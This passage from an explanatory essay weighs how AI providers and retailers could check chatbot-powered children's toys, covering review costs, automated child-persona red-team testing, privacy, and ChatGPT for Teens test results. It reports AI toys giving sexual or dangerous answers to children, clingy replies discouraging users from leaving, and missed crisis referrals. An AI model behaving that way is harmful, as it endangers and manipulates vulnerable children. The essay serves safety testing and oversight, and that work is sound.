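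Many small toymakers could fall between those two figures. A company whose 1,000 bears each sent 50 messages a day, at a fiftieth of a cent per message, would pay the provider $3,650 a year. The provider's margin of $1,095 would just cover one review. A company with 100 bears would pay $365, and the margin would cover five automated tests or about an hour of the specialist's time.

A provider that reviewed only the customers whose fees covered the cost of a review would skip the smallest toymakers, which may need review most. Little-known outside vendors were selling most of the AI toys that campaigners found on Amazon, according to Verghese's *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (2026).

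The toymaker could pay a fee for each review, so that the cost doesn't come out of the provider's margin. A $1,000 fee spread over 1,000 bears would add a dollar to the cost of each one, and FoloToy was charging $99 for Kumma. The provider could also treat reviews as a general business expense, as it presumably does with fraud checks. If it had 10,000 business customers and 200 of them served children, reviewing those 200 once a year would cost $200,000, compared with $10 million for all 10,000.

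The true number of children's products may be higher. PIRG says China has more than 1,500 AI toy companies, according to Straight Arrow News' *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*. Even if all of them bought from the same provider, reviewing each one once would cost about $1.5 million in total. Repeat tests and appeals would raise the cost, but OpenAI or Google could easily afford it.

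Providers can reasonably decline to review every customer because they have so many, but that is a poor reason not to review toymakers. The number of customers is a bigger obstacle to reviewing general chat apps that attract teenagers, because there are probably many more of these apps than toymakers.

### What would a $20 test miss?

In an automated test, one model could play the child and question the toymaker's chatbot while another graded the answers. This is a cheap way to look for rare faults. If the chatbot gives one bad answer in every 1,000, a test of 500 questions has only a 39% chance of catching a bad answer. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 questions, far more than a specialist could ask in ten hours.

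Faults that build up slowly are harder to find. The Alilo rabbit reached sexual topics only in long conversations, so a list of separate questions would probably have missed the problem. Software can also test products through long conversations, but this costs more. Like any classifier, the grading model will make mistakes, and a clingy tone will probably be harder for it to judge than a list of places to look for knives.

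Testing the chatbot also doesn't check the rest of the toy. In 2026 PIRG found that one toy took photographs even though the testers had turned on a setting to prevent it (Giella, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, 2026). Only someone with the physical toy could have noticed this. The $20 test is therefore more useful for deciding which toys a human should test first than for declaring any of them safe.

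### Does closer checking mean reading children's conversations?

Cross warned in the same article that a toy may send nearby conversations to the toymaker, probably to the AI company behind the toy, and perhaps to others. PIRG wants providers to supervise toymakers more closely, but it also worries about how many companies receive what children say. These aims would conflict if supervision meant storing and reading more of those conversations.

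Closer policing mostly doesn't conflict with users' privacy, because a tester can invent the conversations. The same method works for vulnerable adults and teenagers. In Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers who worked with Stanford psychiatrists held more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, covering 13 conditions. They rated one popular app an "unacceptable" risk and identified a safer design without reading any patient's messages.

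Testing a toy with invented conversations can't show how real children use it over several months, such as whether a lonely seven-year-old now talks to her bear for four hours a day. The provider could detect such heavy use without reading any messages, by counting the requests that arrive with each safety identifier. It could then ask the toymaker why some bears are used so much. Privacy is a strong objection to storing everything children say, but a weak one to testing products or counting messages.

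### Would toymakers move to another model?

A toymaker that fails one provider's review can switch to another instead of fixing its toy. FoloToy apparently switched to Coze within two weeks of its suspension, which suggests that the move can be quick. BubblePal, a Chinese gadget that clips onto a soft toy so that a child can talk to it, reportedly runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic can't supervise products like that, however strict their rules are. DeepSeek also publishes models for anyone to download, so a toymaker could run one on its own server without a provider.

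The objection that stricter checks would drive toymakers to other models is serious, but its strength depends on how many leave and how much worse their toys become. As an invented example, suppose stricter checks halved the rate of dangerous answers in the toys that stayed, while the rate doubled in the toys that left. Children would still be safer on average as long as fewer than a third of the toys left. The toymakers most likely to leave are the ones that would fail the checks, but their toys were already unsafe, so switching models might not make those toys much worse.

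Few companies would change supplier to save a dollar per bear. A large brand such as Mattel would also risk its reputation with parents if it left OpenAI to avoid a safety test. The providers could further reduce the incentive to switch by agreeing on the same minimum checks. These checks wouldn't cover models that toymakers download and run themselves, so the providers can't solve the problem alone.

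### Who would lose out?

Strict checks tend to favour large companies, which can afford staff to deal with them. Amazon's rules for ordinary toys show what can go wrong. Amazon told sellers that from 3 September 2025 every children's toy in its US and Canadian stores would need yearly testing or a document check by an approved organisation. Sellers in Europe faced similar demands. According to E-commerce Germany News' *New Amazon policy forces sellers of toys to their knees*, Amazon had approved only 27 testing organisations in Germany and other European markets, and sellers without test reports risked suspension during the Christmas season. Some sellers reportedly had to meet the same requirements even for products meant for adult collectors.

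A provider could cause the same kind of queue if it required reviews without hiring enough reviewers. It could limit the damage by letting anyone build a prototype for a few dozen end users, charging a fee that rises with sales, and promising a decision within a fixed time. But it shouldn't exempt small companies entirely, because a dangerous answer from a small company's toy can harm a child just as much.

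Children might also lose products that benefit them. In *What happens when the toy talks back*, the think tank Brookings calls for shared responsibility and says the goal "is not to ban innovation". The Toy Association, the American industry's trade body, points to privacy laws and a standard for connected products as reassurance for parents, but neither does much about toys that generate their own dialogue. Franz argues that nobody has proven any AI toy safe and beneficial for children. The evidence for benefits does seem thin, which makes any loss hard to measure but doesn't rule it out.

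The robot Miko 3 shows why a test is better than a blanket ban here. In 2026, Giella reports, PIRG found that the robot had become less likely to protest when a tester ended the conversation, and that parents could turn its chatbot off completely. According to Miko, PIRG also credited it with the most consistent safety guardrails. Amazon still removed Miko's toys along with the rabbit and panda that had talked about sex, although a good test could have distinguished between them.

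### How well does OpenAI protect teenagers in its own chatbot?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Because OpenAI controls the whole product, the service shows what a provider can do when no deployer is involved. According to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026), OpenAI promised tighter limits on content about suicide and self-harm, no romantic or sexual chats, and a chatbot that wouldn't suggest it had feelings for the user.

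For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before the launch and half after. They rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, but some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. When a tester posed as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, it wouldn't give her a minimum calorie number or help her hide her habits from her mother, and it told her to see a paediatrician.

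ChatGPT did worse at directing teenagers to crisis hotlines after the launch. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of replies to those prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. For prompts about depression, it fell from 63% to 3%. But the share that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT also still talked like a friend. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

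The sharpest dispute is over alerts to parents. The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, then used the teen accounts to talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the testers that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before the controls fully work. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for longer and still triggered no alerts.

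OpenAI's objection weakens the finding about alerts but doesn't explain the missing hotline referrals or the friendly chatter. The testers acknowledge that a change in the underlying model between July and September could explain part of the drop in referrals. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so its harsh rating isn't obviously due to hostility.

The results show that a provider can leave serious gaps even when it controls the whole product, so its checks on other companies would leave gaps too. They also partly support the providers' argument that specialists know their users better. Some mental health apps designed for teenagers called a parent within 15 minutes of the same kind of disclosure. But another such app did badly in the May tests, so a provider can't assume every specialist is good.

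### Which changes would help most?

The cheapest proposal is a register of every deployer that makes products for children. Cross wants AI companies to keep such a list for themselves, but a public one would be more useful. If a toy panda explained to a child how to light a match, a parent could look up whose model it used and complain to the right company. Deployers might not want competitors to know their supplier, but that seems less important than a parent's interest in knowing. A register would still miss companies that lied about their audience or ran a downloaded model.

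A provider could also create a separate tier of access for children's products, with its own API key. It could then use stricter classifiers on that traffic without affecting other traffic, much as Anthropic confines its relaxed security rules to chosen workspaces. Toymakers would still need a reason to apply for access, and Google would first have to lift its ban on products for under-18s.

Prelaunch tests would catch the worst toys before children got them. If the toymaker later rewrote the system prompt, the provider could run the $20 test again, and a human tester would need to return only if the results got worse. This would work better than a yearly review, which would miss any changes until the next review.

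The most useful change may be a child-safe setting that deployers could turn on in the API. OpenAI built ChatGPT for Teens from settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than as a separate model, so it could presumably offer some of those parts to deployers. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* called separate, age-appropriate versions for minors "the right direction". The teen version's refusal of sexual roleplay was among the protections that worked in testing, and sexual conversation was the worst failure in both Kumma and the Alilo rabbit. A setting like this would protect children even if the toymaker added no other safeguards.

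It would also be easier to apply to a toy than to ChatGPT, because a toymaker could switch the setting on for every toy, while ChatGPT has to identify its young users. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved those accounts into the teen version.

The setting would need a version for younger children, since ChatGPT for Teens treated accounts for 13- and 17-year-olds alike, and a six-year-old needs something different from both. A toymaker that printed "child-safe AI" on the box might also become complacent and stop testing. The setting wouldn't alert parents that a child was in trouble unless the toymaker built a way to do it.

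### What can a shop do that a provider can't?

Shops have recently moved faster than providers. In its letter to Amazon and eBay of 23 November 2026, the coalition led by Fairplay and other groups said companies should show that AI toys are safe "before they reach children". It asked for a halt to sales, refunds for families who had already bought a toy, and corrections to misleading age labels. Many listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but gave an age of 16 to 18 in their settings.

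By 2 December Amazon was removing AI toys from brands it hadn't approved. To be approved, a brand must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy law, get parents' consent where the law requires it, and let parents control their child's activity and data, according to Constantin's *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (2026). Those conditions don't explicitly include the independent tests the coalition wanted, and Franz told Giella it was still unclear how Amazon would decide. The removals covered only the US and Canada.

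*eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eBay went further on 4 December and banned "toys designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot" worldwide. Walmart said it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. Besides public pressure, the shops had legal reasons to act. California's ban on companion chatbots in toys starts in January, and New York's five-year ban on some AI toys for children aged 12 and under follows on 22 February 2027.

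Public pressure hasn't always persuaded retailers to drop a toy. The Consumer Federation of America (2017) reported that when campaigners objected to My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll, Target and Toys "R" Us stopped selling it, but Amazon took no action despite repeated requests. Some consumer advocates now argue that parents can't rely on companies to decide which toys are safe, and want states to ban AI toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

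Shops also make mistakes. Amazon's UK site removed a plush rabbit that had given sexual answers, but the toy came back 48 hours later under a different seller and Amazon had to remove it again, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). In Australia, a consumer group bought 24 children's products from Amazon, eBay, Shein and AliExpress. Although a battery compartment is much easier to check than a chatbot, 17 of the products had serious failures under the mandatory button-battery rules, according to CHOICE's *17 of 24 toys purchased through online marketplaces found to be unsafe*.

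| What needs checking | The shop | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| The finished toy, with its camera, voice and phone app | Can test it before selling it | Sees only what reaches the model, unless it buys the toy |
| The age on the box and in the listing | Already has both | Has to look them up |
| A toy that runs on a rival's or a downloaded model | Can refuse to sell it | Has no control over it |
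| A change to the toy's software after sale | Has to test the toy again | Can notice a new system prompt |
| Toys already in people's homes | Can warn buyers and offer refunds | Can block the model's replies at once |
| Toys sold on the maker's own website, and most therapy or companion apps | Has no control over them | Can check them if they use its model |

The two kinds of check would work better together. Amazon could ask each toymaker which model its toy uses and require proof that the provider has registered and tested the product. A toymaker would then have a strong reason to tell its provider the truth, because it would otherwise lose its Amazon listing. Toys that run on downloaded models would need another way to qualify, such as testing by an independent laboratory. Otherwise, the large providers would control who can sell a talking toy on Amazon.
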